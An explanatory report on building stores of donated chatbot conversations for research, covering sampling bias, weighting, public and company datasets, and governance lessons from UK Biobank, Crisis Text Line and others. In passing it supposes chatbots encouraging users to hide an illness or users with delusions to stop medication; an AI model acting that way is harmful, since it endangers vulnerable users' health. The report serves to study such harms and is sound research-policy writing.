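Suppose 1,000 users are invited to donate, and 100 of them (10%) have had sensitive conversations, for example about suicidal thoughts. If 10% of these people donate and 20% of everyone else does, the store gets 10 donors who have had sensitive conversations and 180 who haven't. The first group then makes up 5.3% of donors (10 of 190), about half its share of the invited users.

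In general, if a fraction *p* of users have sensitive chats, and they donate at rate *a* while others donate at rate *b*, their share of donors is:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table keeps *p* at 10% and *b* at 20%.

| Donation rate among people with sensitive chats | Donors with sensitive chats | Share of all donors |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 10 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 20 | 10% |
| 40% | 40 | 18% |

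The situation in the last row could arise if people who feel a chatbot harmed them want somebody to investigate. Inviting a million people instead of 1,000 would produce the same percentages, so making a store larger wouldn't fix this bias.

Researchers could easily correct the result if they knew the ratio of *a* to *b*, but they rarely know it, because they can't see the chats of people who refuse.

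### When weighting helps

Researchers often try to correct a sample by weighting, which means counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. They usually weight by traits they can compare with official statistics, such as age and sex.

Weighting by age works if age explains the whole difference in donation rates between people with sensitive chats and other users. Suppose half of the 1,000 users are under 30, including 90 of the 100 people with sensitive chats. Younger users donate at a rate of 10% and older users at 30%, whether or not their chats are sensitive.

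| | Under 30 | 30 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Users with sensitive chats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Donors | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Donors with sensitive chats | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Without weighting, 12 of the 200 donors (6%) have sensitive chats. If each younger donor counts as 10 people and each older donor as 3⅓, those 12 donors represent 90 younger people and 10 older people. That total of 100 gives the correct 10%.

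Now suppose that sensitive chats are equally common at every age, but people who have them donate half as often out of embarrassment. Each age group then shows 5.3% instead of 10%. Weighting by age leaves the answer at 5.3%, and so would weighting by sex if embarrassment affected men and women equally. Real donors probably fall between these two cases, so weighting would remove part of the bias, and nobody could tell from the donated chats how much was left.

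Weighting also relies heavily on the few donors in underrepresented groups. In the Pennsylvania study, only about 31 of the 408 people (7.6%) were 55 or over, compared with 17.4% of the wider Prolific sample. To match that sample, each of them would have to count as more than two people, so a few with unusual habits could noticeably change the results. Weighting can't correct for a group with no donors, such as children in a store that accepts only adults.

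### Which conversations donors leave in

Suppose each of the 100 people with sensitive chats has 20 sensitive conversations, or 2,000 in total. If ten of them donate and each first deletes 15, the store receives 50 sensitive conversations, or 2.5% of the total. Researchers could still count ten donors who had discussed something sensitive, but they would see only a quarter of those donors' sensitive conversations.

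A donor might also remove only the worst part. Helen Marsh could delete the chats about hiding her illness from Joan and leave in the ones about employment rules. A researcher would then see only the chatbot's sensible advice. The software that helps donors review their chats could count how many they removed on each broad subject. Donors would have to agree to this too, since even a count reveals something, but researchers would at least know where the gaps were.

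Many people also divide their conversations between services. In the Pennsylvania study, 312 of the 408 donors (76.5%) used another chatbot, such as Gemini, Claude or Character.AI, more than once a month, and the team did not collect those histories. If someone uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets and a companion app for company, even their complete ChatGPT history would make them look like a person who never confides in AI.

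### The AI Observatory

Combining collections can reduce dependence on any single group of donors. A team led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, who recently completed a doctorate at MIT, did this for the AI Observatory, a public platform for studying how people use AI. Longpre told Guo that "no single company report tells the whole story."

The Observatory contains 85,633 exchanges from 24,521 conversations. They involve about 5,000 people and 52 versions of AI models, and date from 2023 to 2025. MINT Research's *An independent AI-use audit finds what company reports miss* lists the seven sources:

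- WildChat
- LMSYS-Chat-1M
- Chatbot Arena, whose conversations come from the same website as LMSYS-Chat-1M
- ShareGPT
- AI Archive
- Grok conversations that users had shared
- the National Internet Observatory, a project at Northeastern University in which volunteers let researchers record their online activity

The team labelled the conversations using 145 features, which cover what the user wanted, the style of the interaction, the form of the answer, the topic and any sensitive use. Some labels apply to a single message or reply and others to an exchange or a whole conversation. The team publishes the labels but not the text, which avoids adding another public copy of people's chats. A reader who doubts a label therefore has to look for the conversation in the original collection, which should be feasible for WildChat and harder for a source that restricts access.

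Guo describes the conversations as collected with users' consent, which is fair for WildChat but doubtful for the shared Grok chats.

The Observatory's best-known result concerns Anthropic's reports on AI and work. The team applied Anthropic's method for selecting work-related conversations to its own collection, and the method would have removed 48% of them. MINT Research gives these figures for how often sensitive subjects appeared:

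| Subject | Conversations the method would remove | Anthropic's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

The right-hand column probably describes the Observatory's conversations that Anthropic's method would keep, although MINT Research's wording is unclear. If so, sexual content appeared in about 9% of the whole collection but 2.4% of the selected conversations.

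Anthropic told Guo that its reports address specific questions from its research teams, and that independent research matters. OpenAI did not respond. Anthropic's answer is reasonable, because a study of how AI changes jobs does not need to cover erotic role-play. Anthropic's January Economic Index also included some personal and educational use, and classed 46% of consumer conversations as related to work. But other people can mislead readers by quoting a report about work as if it described everything people do with Claude.

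The 48% is therefore evidence of a difference in scope, but not an estimate of how much AI use, or even Claude use, Anthropic leaves out. The figure depends on how many conversations the team took from each source. If the method removed 30% of one collection and 60% of another, it would remove 45% of an equal mixture, but 52.5% if three-quarters of the conversations came from the second collection. None of the Observatory's seven sources is a random sample of users, and mixing them doesn't produce one.

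The same problem affects the Observatory's comparisons between companies. The team found more coding with Anthropic's models, more role-play and social conversation with Gemini, more homework with ChatGPT, and more news and politics with Grok, where misinformation was also concentrated. These differences may be real, but one source contains only Grok chats that people shared, and people may be more likely to share an argument about politics than a request for help with a spreadsheet.

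The team also found that WildChat conversations grew longer and contained more small talk between 2023 and 2025. It interprets this as a sign of growing companionship, but different people may instead have started visiting the site. Sensitive exchanges became rarer over the same period. Stronger safeguards could explain this, but so could missing data, since the public version of WildChat-4.8M leaves out conversations that automatic checks flagged as toxic.

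The Observatory is most useful for showing how much results depend on which conversations are chosen, and other researchers can repeat the analysis with its labels. Its 24,521 conversations are too few to search for rare harms.

### Comparing company samples

Company samples are far larger, but their results also differ from one another. The table shows the share of conversations or requests that each company classed as work.

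| Company | Share for work | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 14% | Conversations with several Google products |
| OpenAI | 32.2% | Requests to ChatGPT from consumers |
| Anthropic | 46% | Conversations on Claude.ai |

Nordqvist (2026) explains in *What Google's new AI study tells us* that Google's figure includes AI Mode, which answers questions inside Google Search. Many people use it for things they would previously have done with an ordinary search. The companies also define work differently and studied different periods, so the figures can't show whose customers use AI more at work.

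Each company also leaves people out. For a large study of ChatGPT use in 2025, OpenAI excluded deleted chats, users who weren't logged in, people under 18, people who had opted out of training and accounts it had banned, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. These exclusions are sensible for a study of ordinary use, but researchers who study misuse would particularly want the banned accounts. For a study of emotional use, Anthropic drew 4,459,238 conversations from 13 days in April 2025, but only from the Free and Pro plans, so the sample could not show how people confide in a chatbot through an employer's account.

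Missing business accounts may explain part of a mismatch between AI companies' chat logs and surveys of workers. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) describes a study by Bick and colleagues that compared the tasks workers said they used AI for with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft. The correlation was as low as 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The logs recorded no use of AI for directing an organisation's operations, a category that covers 43% of workers.

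Workers may misremember what they do, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the logs are wrong. But some managers have very likely asked ChatGPT for help with running a team, and the software that sorts the logs may put such requests under writing or advice.

Public collections have a different bias. Anthropic says they lean towards casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI. The company has an interest in making its own data look better, but the image prompts in WildChat and the model tests in LMSYS-Chat-1M support its claim. Researchers studying how people use AI at work can therefore get misleading results from both public collections and company samples of consumer accounts.

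### The same question in two public collections

Public collections also differ from each other. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users in the ShareChat and WildChat collections respond to a chatbot's claims. An AI model labelled users' replies to 489,283 English-language answers as accepting a claim or recommendation, checking it ("What is your source?"), challenging it by saying it was wrong, or doing none of these.

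| | ShareChat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 44,847 | 53,160 |
| Average number of answers with a reply | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Replies that accepted, checked or challenged a claim | 80% | 66% |
| Share of those that checked or challenged | 30.3% | 25.2% |

A researcher who studied only ShareChat would find conversations twice as long as those in WildChat, and users questioning chatbots somewhat more often. People may choose to share conversations in which they argued with a chatbot. But Biswas and Lin's ShareChat sample also covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity in their normal interfaces, whereas WildChat has only OpenAI's models on a plain web page. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the users, the models or the interface.

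Biswas and Lin's combined rate of checking and challenging is 28.7%, and ShareChat supplied about two-thirds of the replies behind it. Weighting each collection equally would give 27.8%. The mixture hardly matters here because the two rates are fairly close, but it would matter much more for sexual content or role-play, which vary widely between collections.

Definitions can affect a result even more than the choice of users. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of donated ChatGPT histories, found that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations. This is compatible with Biswas and Lin's result, because they covered all subjects, counted "Are you sure?" and corrections, and looked only at answers that got a reply. But a journalist could cite Biswas and Lin to report that people often question chatbots, or *State of the Prompt* to report that they almost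 never do.

### Would a random panel solve the problem?

Researchers could use probability sampling, which means inviting people at random so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center (2023) did this for a survey about chatbots. It selected every Hispanic man and every non-Hispanic Black or Asian man from its standing panel of American adults, and drew the panel's other members at random at lower rates. It then weighted each person to make up for the different rates. For example, if a survey invites everyone in one group and a quarter of another, each person in the second group counts as four.

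Most large panels of donated chats rely on volunteers instead. The Rutgers panel has 73,852 Americans who opted in, and its published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Epoch AI publishes figures drawn from the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 American members of YouGov's panel, most of whom originally signed up to take surveys. The National Internet Observatory also depends on volunteers. MINT Research's account gives no indication that they were selected at random, so researchers shouldn't treat the Observatory's chats as a probability sample without evidence of random selection.

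The Rutgers results illustrate why a large sample can still be unrepresentative. In one report, a classifier found that 22% of conversations were about health and a fifth of those were about emotional support, or about 4.4% of all conversations. OpenAI's figure for companionship and social and emotional issues was 1.9% of messages. The studies counted different things in different populations, so both figures could be correct. But if people who like talking about their feelings were also more willing to join the Rutgers panel, researchers could not detect this from its 3.4 million conversations.

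Random selection determines who is invited, but people can still refuse. Suppose a panel of 10,000 adults matched the surveys, so that 49% had used a chatbot, and 27% of those users donated. The store would get about 1,300 histories. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a given week. At that rate, only about two of the donors would do so each week.

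A panel's main advantage is that researchers can learn something about the people who refuse. Before mentioning donation, the researchers could ask every member a few questions about how they use chatbots. In the first example above, they would learn that 100 of the 1,000 users had sensitive conversations. They could then count each of the 10 donors with sensitive conversations as 10 people and each of the 180 other donors as five, which would restore the correct share of 10%.

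This works only if people answer honestly and the 10 donors resemble the 90 who refused. If the people with the worst experiences refuse most often, the store would have the right number of users who discuss sensitive topics, but their conversations would seem milder than they really were. Still, weighting by what people say they discuss with chatbots should work better than weighting by age and sex alone.

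A store could use a random panel to estimate how common ordinary problems are, and recruit through clinics and support groups to study rare ones. It would need to record how each donor joined and count the groups separately. If the store combined 100 people from a support group for delusions with 1,300 panel members, a reader could wrongly conclude that at least one chatbot user in 14 has delusions.

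## Who should hold the store and under what rules

People who donate their chats would depend on the holder to protect their privacy, because nobody can reliably make a full chat history anonymous. The holder could be a university archive, a charity or data trust, a public agency, a users' cooperative, a consortium of AI companies, or each company separately.

The same questions apply to every possible holder: whether it is independent of the AI companies, can keep the records secure, owes users a legal duty, has funding that will last, could refuse a demand from the state, and can be made to change if it makes a serious mistake. Other fields have tried several of these arrangements, and some went badly wrong.

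### UK Biobank

The Center for Humane Technology cites UK Biobank as evidence that other fields have solved the problem of sharing sensitive data. UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, who joined between 2006 and 2010. Researchers from universities, companies and governments can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest. Staff check the applicants, ethicists at Oxford review the applications, and an access committee led by the charity's board oversees approval. Each institution then signs a standard three-year contract and must publish its findings, return its results to UK Biobank and report every year.

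From 2012 to 2024, UK Biobank let approved researchers download data without names or addresses, and more than 4,000 projects did so. The contract required researchers to delete their copies when their projects ended. UK Biobank (2026) acknowledges in a report by its Oversight Committee that about 700 institutions have not confirmed they did this.

In August 2024 UK Biobank moved most research to a controlled research environment, which blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still download their own results, and nobody checked whether a file labelled as results contained people's records.

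On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found three listings, including one that offered records on all 500,000 volunteers. In two cases, people who weren't registered on the project had used a colleague's login. UK Biobank's monitoring had missed all three. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but much of what it knows comes from the hospitals where the data leaked.

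The access committee had approved the projects, but not the people who borrowed the logins. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight must continue after a committee grants access.

UK Biobank closed the system on 23 April and emailed 28,582 researchers, some of whom later reported missed or threatened thesis deadlines. In *A message to our participants*, its chief executive, Collins, promised a limit on the size of exported files. That would do little to protect a store of chats, because Helen Marsh's nine conversations would take up less space than many charts. UK Biobank then decided to keep the system closed until it could check what left it. In *UKB-RAP*, it announced a phased return from September, with no downloads of results at first, manual checks later in the year and automated checks by early 2027. The University of Manchester's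 *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, still refers to a "staged reopening".

Opinions differ on how much harm the leaks did. UK Biobank says it knows of no volunteer who has been identified from its data without their cooperation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute replies that the data leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year, and that two facts can be enough to find a participant. UK Biobank accepts that some scientists accidentally posted data on public websites. By 22 May, 276 of the about 425,000 volunteers it could contact had asked to withdraw.

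A similar leak from a chat store would probably be worse. UK Biobank withholds rare occupations and unedited free text because they could identify people. A chat store would consist mostly of free text, much of it as revealing as Helen's.

### Sending questions instead of copies

The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System monitors the safety of medicines without a central store. Hospitals and insurers keep their own records in a common format. To find out whether a drug causes strokes, for example, a coordinating centre sends each of them the same program. They run it on their own computers and return only the results.

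In a distributed system like Sentinel, a thief cannot steal the whole collection from one place. But Sentinel can count strokes because medical records have codes for them. Chats have no code for "encouraged the user to hide an illness", so researchers would have to rely on an AI model's labels, as Anthropic's partners did.

The European Genome-phenome Archive stores genetic and clinical data from thousands of studies, but a committee for each study, not the archive, decides who may use that study's data, following the terms its participants accepted. Approved researchers can then download the files.

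A chat store that took over existing collections could copy this, so that each study's donors kept rules at least as strict as those they had agreed to. The drawback is that it can delay research, because a researcher who needs data from ten studies may have to satisfy ten committees, and committee members may move on to other work and stop answering. Downloading also creates the problem that UK Biobank had with old copies.

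### Social Science One

Social Science One relied on the company under study to supply its data. Two American academics, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, founded it in 2018 to give researchers Facebook data without letting Facebook choose the researchers or approve their findings. Charitable foundations paid for the research, and academics reviewed the proposals.

Facebook took so long to deliver that the foundations threatened to withdraw in 2019. In February 2020 it released figures on about 38 million web addresses that people had shared, with noise added for differential privacy.

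In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it had given researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not determine. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the data didn't match a report the company had published. Facebook apologised and called it a technical error. By then, researchers had spent a year and a half studying American politics with data that left out many of the people least interested in politics.

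The academics and foundations were independent of Facebook, but they could not compare the data with its internal records. A store that receives conversations from AI companies would need an auditor who can make that comparison. Donated histories could help the auditor, who could look for a sample of the donors' conversations in a company's files and investigate any that were missing.

### Crisis Text Line

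Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers exchange text messages with people in distress, many of them suicidal. In 2016 it invited researchers to apply for access, through a controlled system, to conversations without names. Outside academics and ethicists reviewed the proposals, and each study needed an ethics board's approval. On its website, the charity ruled out commercial use with the words "Never ever ever."

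Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*, describes what happened next:

- **July 2017:** the promise was gone from the website by the end of the month.
- **August 2017:** the charity told its ethics committee that it was ending the research system.
- **November 2017:** a for-profit company, Loris.ai, came into existence.
- **January 2018:** Loris.ai received a licence to use the conversations, with which it planned to build customer-service software. The same person was chief executive of both organisations.

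Reierson is a former volunteer who campaigns for reform of the charity, but he takes these dates from archived web pages, emails and public records. He also cites Megan Ranney, a committee member, who said the charity had not told the committee about its plans.

Politico reported in January 2022 that Crisis Text Line was sharing data with Loris.ai. Three days later the charity stopped and asked Loris.ai to delete the data it had, according to *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025). Eysenbach edits the journal that published a 2019 paper on the charity's research programme. He found no reason to retract that paper, and he recommends that organisations set up independent ethics boards, as the charity had done.

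Independence did not help much here because the committee only gave advice. It reported to the charity's chief data scientist, and the charity could license the conversations without telling the committee. A store's committee should be able to veto new recipients and new uses. The ban on selling data should also be in a legal document that the board cannot change alone, since a charity short of money may have sympathetic reasons for breaking a promise on its website.

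### The ChatGPT Data Collective

A users' cooperative would let donors decide these questions themselves. The ChatGPT Data Collective, an early example, started in July 2025 and uses Vana's system for pooling people's data. Members upload their exported ChatGPT histories and receive digital tokens according to the amount and quality of the data. Token holders vote on who may use the collection and how, and members can delete their data at any time, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT Data Collective launches to give users control* (2025). Software rejects uploads that are too similar to ones already in the collection, according to Vana's *ChatGPT DataDAO Example*. This makes it harder to earn tokens twice for the same chats.

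Members have more formal power here than UK Biobank's volunteers do. But if votes depend on tokens, heavy users get more votes. If 100 of 1,000 members held 60% of the tokens, they could approve a sale that the other 900 all opposed. If members can sell their tokens, an AI company might also be able to buy influence.

The tokens also encourage members to vote for sales. Vana (2025) promotes "data sales" as part of its collectives' appeal. Vana's *Spotify Users Vote to Sell Their Data* reports that members of another collective voted to license their pooled Spotify listening records to an AI company. Selling chats about illness is riskier than selling listening records, which is fairly harmless. A member who deleted her file after the vote could not retrieve the buyer's copy.

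Many people seem willing to join such schemes. Vana has over a million users across more than 20 data pools, according to MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*. A cooperative for safety research could give each member one vote and prohibit selling the data. It would still need to stop a small, active group from controlling decisions that most members ignored.

### Comparing the holders

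The table gives a rough judgement of each kind of holder. A well-run organisation could do better than its type suggests.

| Holder | Independence from AI companies | Security | Legal duty to users | Steady funding | Power to refuse the state | Means of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University archive | Fairly good, but universities accept AI companies' grants | Good at experienced archives | Data protection law and research ethics rules | Mixed; grants end | Moderate, with legal protection for research | Ethics board, funders, regulator |
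| Charity or data trust | Good if it limits company gifts | Has to build or rent it | Strong in a trust, weaker in a charity | Weak without an endowment | Limited by legal costs | Courts, charity regulator |
| Public agency | Good | Usually strong | Strong if a statute sets it | Depends on the government | Weak without a secrecy law | Parliament, courts, auditors |
| Users' cooperative | Good unless members sell | Has to build or rent it | Strong towards members | Weak | Limited by legal costs | Members' vote |
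| Industry consortium | Poor | Strong | Contracts and data protection law | Good while members agree | Has lawyers, but may compromise | Mainly regulators and courts |
| Each company | Poor | Usually strong | Contracts and data protection law | Good, but can stop | Has lawyers, but may compromise | Mainly regulators and courts |

Charities and data trusts differ in whom they serve. A charity's directors must pursue its purpose, such as making AI safer, which could conflict with a donor's wish for privacy. The trustees of a data trust would have to act in the donors' interests, and donors could take them to court if they didn't. But it is uncertain whether the law treats conversations as property that a trust can hold, so a trust might have to hold the donors' contractual rights instead.

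A public agency can have the strongest secrecy laws, but people who have asked a chatbot about immigration or unpaid tax may not want to give their chats to the government. Public money can also run out. Britain's new Health Data Research Service has funding for only five years, according to *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) by medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical privacy.

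The Center for Humane Technology would ideally like AI companies to build a shared system for answering researchers' questions. This system could cover far more users than any donated store and make it easier to compare chatbots. But the companies would control the data and could agree on definitions that made all their products look safe.

No candidate does well on every test. For donated chats, the best choice is probably a trust or charity with strict rules. It would rent a secure system from a university or public body that already runs one. The trust or charity would decide who got access and the host would control the computers, so neither could quietly sell the data without the other. AI companies' full traffic should stay on their own systems, because copying it would expose millions of people who never agreed to donate.

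### The Five Safes

The Five Safes are a set of rules for giving researchers access to sensitive data. They cover whether the project, people, data, setting and outputs are safe. The rules developed from a model that Britain's Office for National Statistics published in 2003.

Suppose a psychologist wants to know how often chatbots encourage people to hide an illness from their families. She applies to a store that holds 1,300 chat histories.

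1. **Safe project.** She explains why the study would benefit the public and why she needs to read conversations. The access committee includes donors, a clinician and a security specialist, and nobody whom an AI company pays. It gives her only the conversations that mention illness, which come from 400 donors, and lists the study on a public register.
2. **Safe people.** The store checks her identity and trains her. Her university signs a contract that makes it liable for misuse. She logs in with a physical key as well as a password, which makes it harder for a colleague to borrow her account.
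3. **Safe data.** Staff remove names and contact details and replace "Tarrow" with "a small town". They leave in Helen's profession, because the psychologist has to judge the chatbot's advice about her job. Helen is still identifiable, so the other rules have to protect her.
4. **Safe setting.** The psychologist works on the store's computers through a connection that blocks copying and internet access. An AI model finds conversations about hiding an illness, and she reads them to correct its mistakes. The system records every file she opens.
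5. **Safe outputs.** She asks to take out a table, a quotation and a classifier that she trained on the chats. A member of staff checks each one before it leaves.

In her table, the chatbot encouraged 23 donors to hide an illness, 21 of them under 50 and two older. UK Biobank tells its researchers to suppress very small numbers and round others to a multiple of at least five. Under similar rules, the checker releases the total as 25 and removes both age figures, because readers could work out the smaller one by subtraction if it alone were removed.

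The quotation is the chatbot's reply about Joan. The checker asks for a paraphrase unless Helen agrees to publication. The classifier stays inside the store because it might reproduce text from the chats. UK Biobank's committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that people could extract participants' records from an AI model trained on those records.

The rules protect people only if the holder applies them strictly. UK Biobank followed the Five Safes for years, but its "safe setting" was a contract requiring researchers to keep their copies secure, and its check for "safe outputs" was a staff review of publications. Neither measure stopped a file of records from leaving its system.

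UK Biobank estimated that checking every output would take more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 350 researchers it emailed in April. A new chat store might have only a few hundred users and could manage with a small team, although text takes longer to check than tables.

Strict settings can also prevent useful research. Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that some of her field's work isn't feasible on UK Biobank's platform and would stop without exemptions. Safety researchers would have a similar problem if they wanted to replay donated chats on a new commercial model. They would have to send the text to the company or persuade it to run its model inside the store's system. The second option is much safer for donors, but companies guard their models closely and may refuse.

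### One store or a network

A single store would need only one security team and one access committee. It could also combine one donor's histories from several chatbots, which separate stores could not easily do.

Supporters of a network want several holders to keep their own records and answer the same questions, as Sentinel's partners do. A court order against one holder, or a bad decision by its board, would then affect only part of the collection. Rocher favours OpenSAFELY, a British platform that runs researchers' code on health records instead of giving researchers the records.

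A network of stores doesn't necessarily reduce the average risk. Suppose a single store has a 1% chance of leaking everything in a year. If five smaller stores each had the same 1% chance, a leak somewhere would be almost five times as likely, but each leak would expose only a fifth of the donors, so the expected number of exposed people would be the same. Five small teams might also have weaker security than one large team.

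Networks of stores can also miss rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, five stores with 300,000 conversations each would have about three cases per store on average, or 15 in total. If each store withheld counts below five, about four of the five would report nothing. The stores could solve this by combining their encrypted counts and applying the five-case minimum only to the total.

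A new project should probably start with one small store, because skilled staff are scarce and researchers need to read the text. It should still use a common format, so that researchers can later study questions across this and other collections.

### Company money and model training

AI companies have money, and it seems fair for them to help pay for studies of their products' risks. *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* (Masiello, 2025) proposes that research funders bring companies and researchers together to plan studies of chatbots and young people's mental health. Masiello, whose firm advises several AI companies, argues that both could benefit, since the research might show which safeguards work.

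A store that needed an AI company's money might avoid offending that company. Funders can also gain formal power, as at UK Biobank, whose board includes representatives of its main funders, such as Wellcome and the Medical Research Council. That is reasonable for a medical charity, but if AI companies had the same arrangement, they would help govern research into their own products.

The best way to use company money would be a compulsory levy that a regulator collects and passes on to the store, because no company could stop paying after an unwelcome finding. Without a levy, the store could accept gifts paid in full at the start, give donors no board seats, and limit each company's share of the budget. If one company supplied 60% of the budget, its departure would probably close the store, but the store could survive losing 10% by making cuts.

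Companies may also want to train models on the chats. Their best argument is that a model could learn from real conversations to respond better to people in distress. Some donors would be glad if their worst experience helped to spare someone else a similar one. The fees companies pay to train on the chats could also make the store less dependent on grants.

The store should prohibit commercial training by default, because training is hard to reverse when a donor withdraws and would also spoil the chats as a test. If a company trained its next model on a donor's chats, a good reply to that donor's questions would no longer show how the model responds to people whose chats it was not trained on. Companies could instead submit models for testing inside the store's system and receive the results.

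### Reporting a dangerous finding

Suppose a researcher discovers that a chatbot's latest version encourages users with delusions to stop taking their medicine. One view is that she should tell the company privately and wait for a fix. Computer security researchers often do this, giving a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw. Waiting makes sense for a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, because publishing the prompt would teach others to use it.

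The opposing view is that users need to know immediately. The advice about medicine harms people who aren't trying to misuse anything, and a warning could help their families and doctors. A company might also use the delay to prepare its defence.

The store could tell the company and the relevant regulator about a finding as soon as a second researcher had confirmed it. It would warn the public within days about a harm to ordinary users, but withhold instructions that someone could misuse until the company had fixed the fault or 90 days had passed. The company could correct errors of fact but could not block publication.

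A researcher may also learn from a chat that its donor is in danger. The chat could be months old, and the researcher shouldn't know who wrote it. Before accepting a chat history, the store should ask whether the donor would want to be contacted in such a case. A separate trustee who held the contact details could then get in touch without revealing the donor's name to the researcher.

### Who can remove the holder

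UK Biobank largely investigated itself. The chair of its Oversight Committee also chairs its audit and risk committee, and another member chairs the access committee. medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* criticises the choice of UK Biobank's general counsel as the Oversight Committee's secretary. The Oversight Committee did hire an independent risk expert, and it openly criticised management for informing the board and volunteers too slowly. UK Biobank has promised to carry out all nine of the committee's recommendations, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*.

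Outsiders had more immediate power over UK Biobank than its volunteers, who could only complain or leave one at a time. UK Biobank closed its platform because the government asked it to. According to its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, reopening depends on outside security experts and on the public bodies that supply health records.

No supplier could put similar pressure on a store of donated chats, so its founding documents would have to give that power to someone. Donors have the best claim, since they bear the risk. But many would not vote, and AI company employees or a political group could join in large numbers to take control. A regulator has more expertise, but a government could use the regulator to install a friendlier board after an embarrassing study.

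It would be safer to make suspension easier than removal. An outside auditor could stop access for 30 days on its own authority if it suspected a leak or unauthorised use. Permanent removal would need a court's approval, which the auditor, the regulator or a set share of donors could request. AI companies and funders would have no vote.

The founding documents should also name a successor, bound by the same rules, in case the holder fails or runs out of money. Otherwise, an administrator trying to pay the holder's debts might treat the conversations as the most valuable asset to sell. Donors should have time to withdraw before any transfer, and if no suitable successor will take the records, the holder should delete them.
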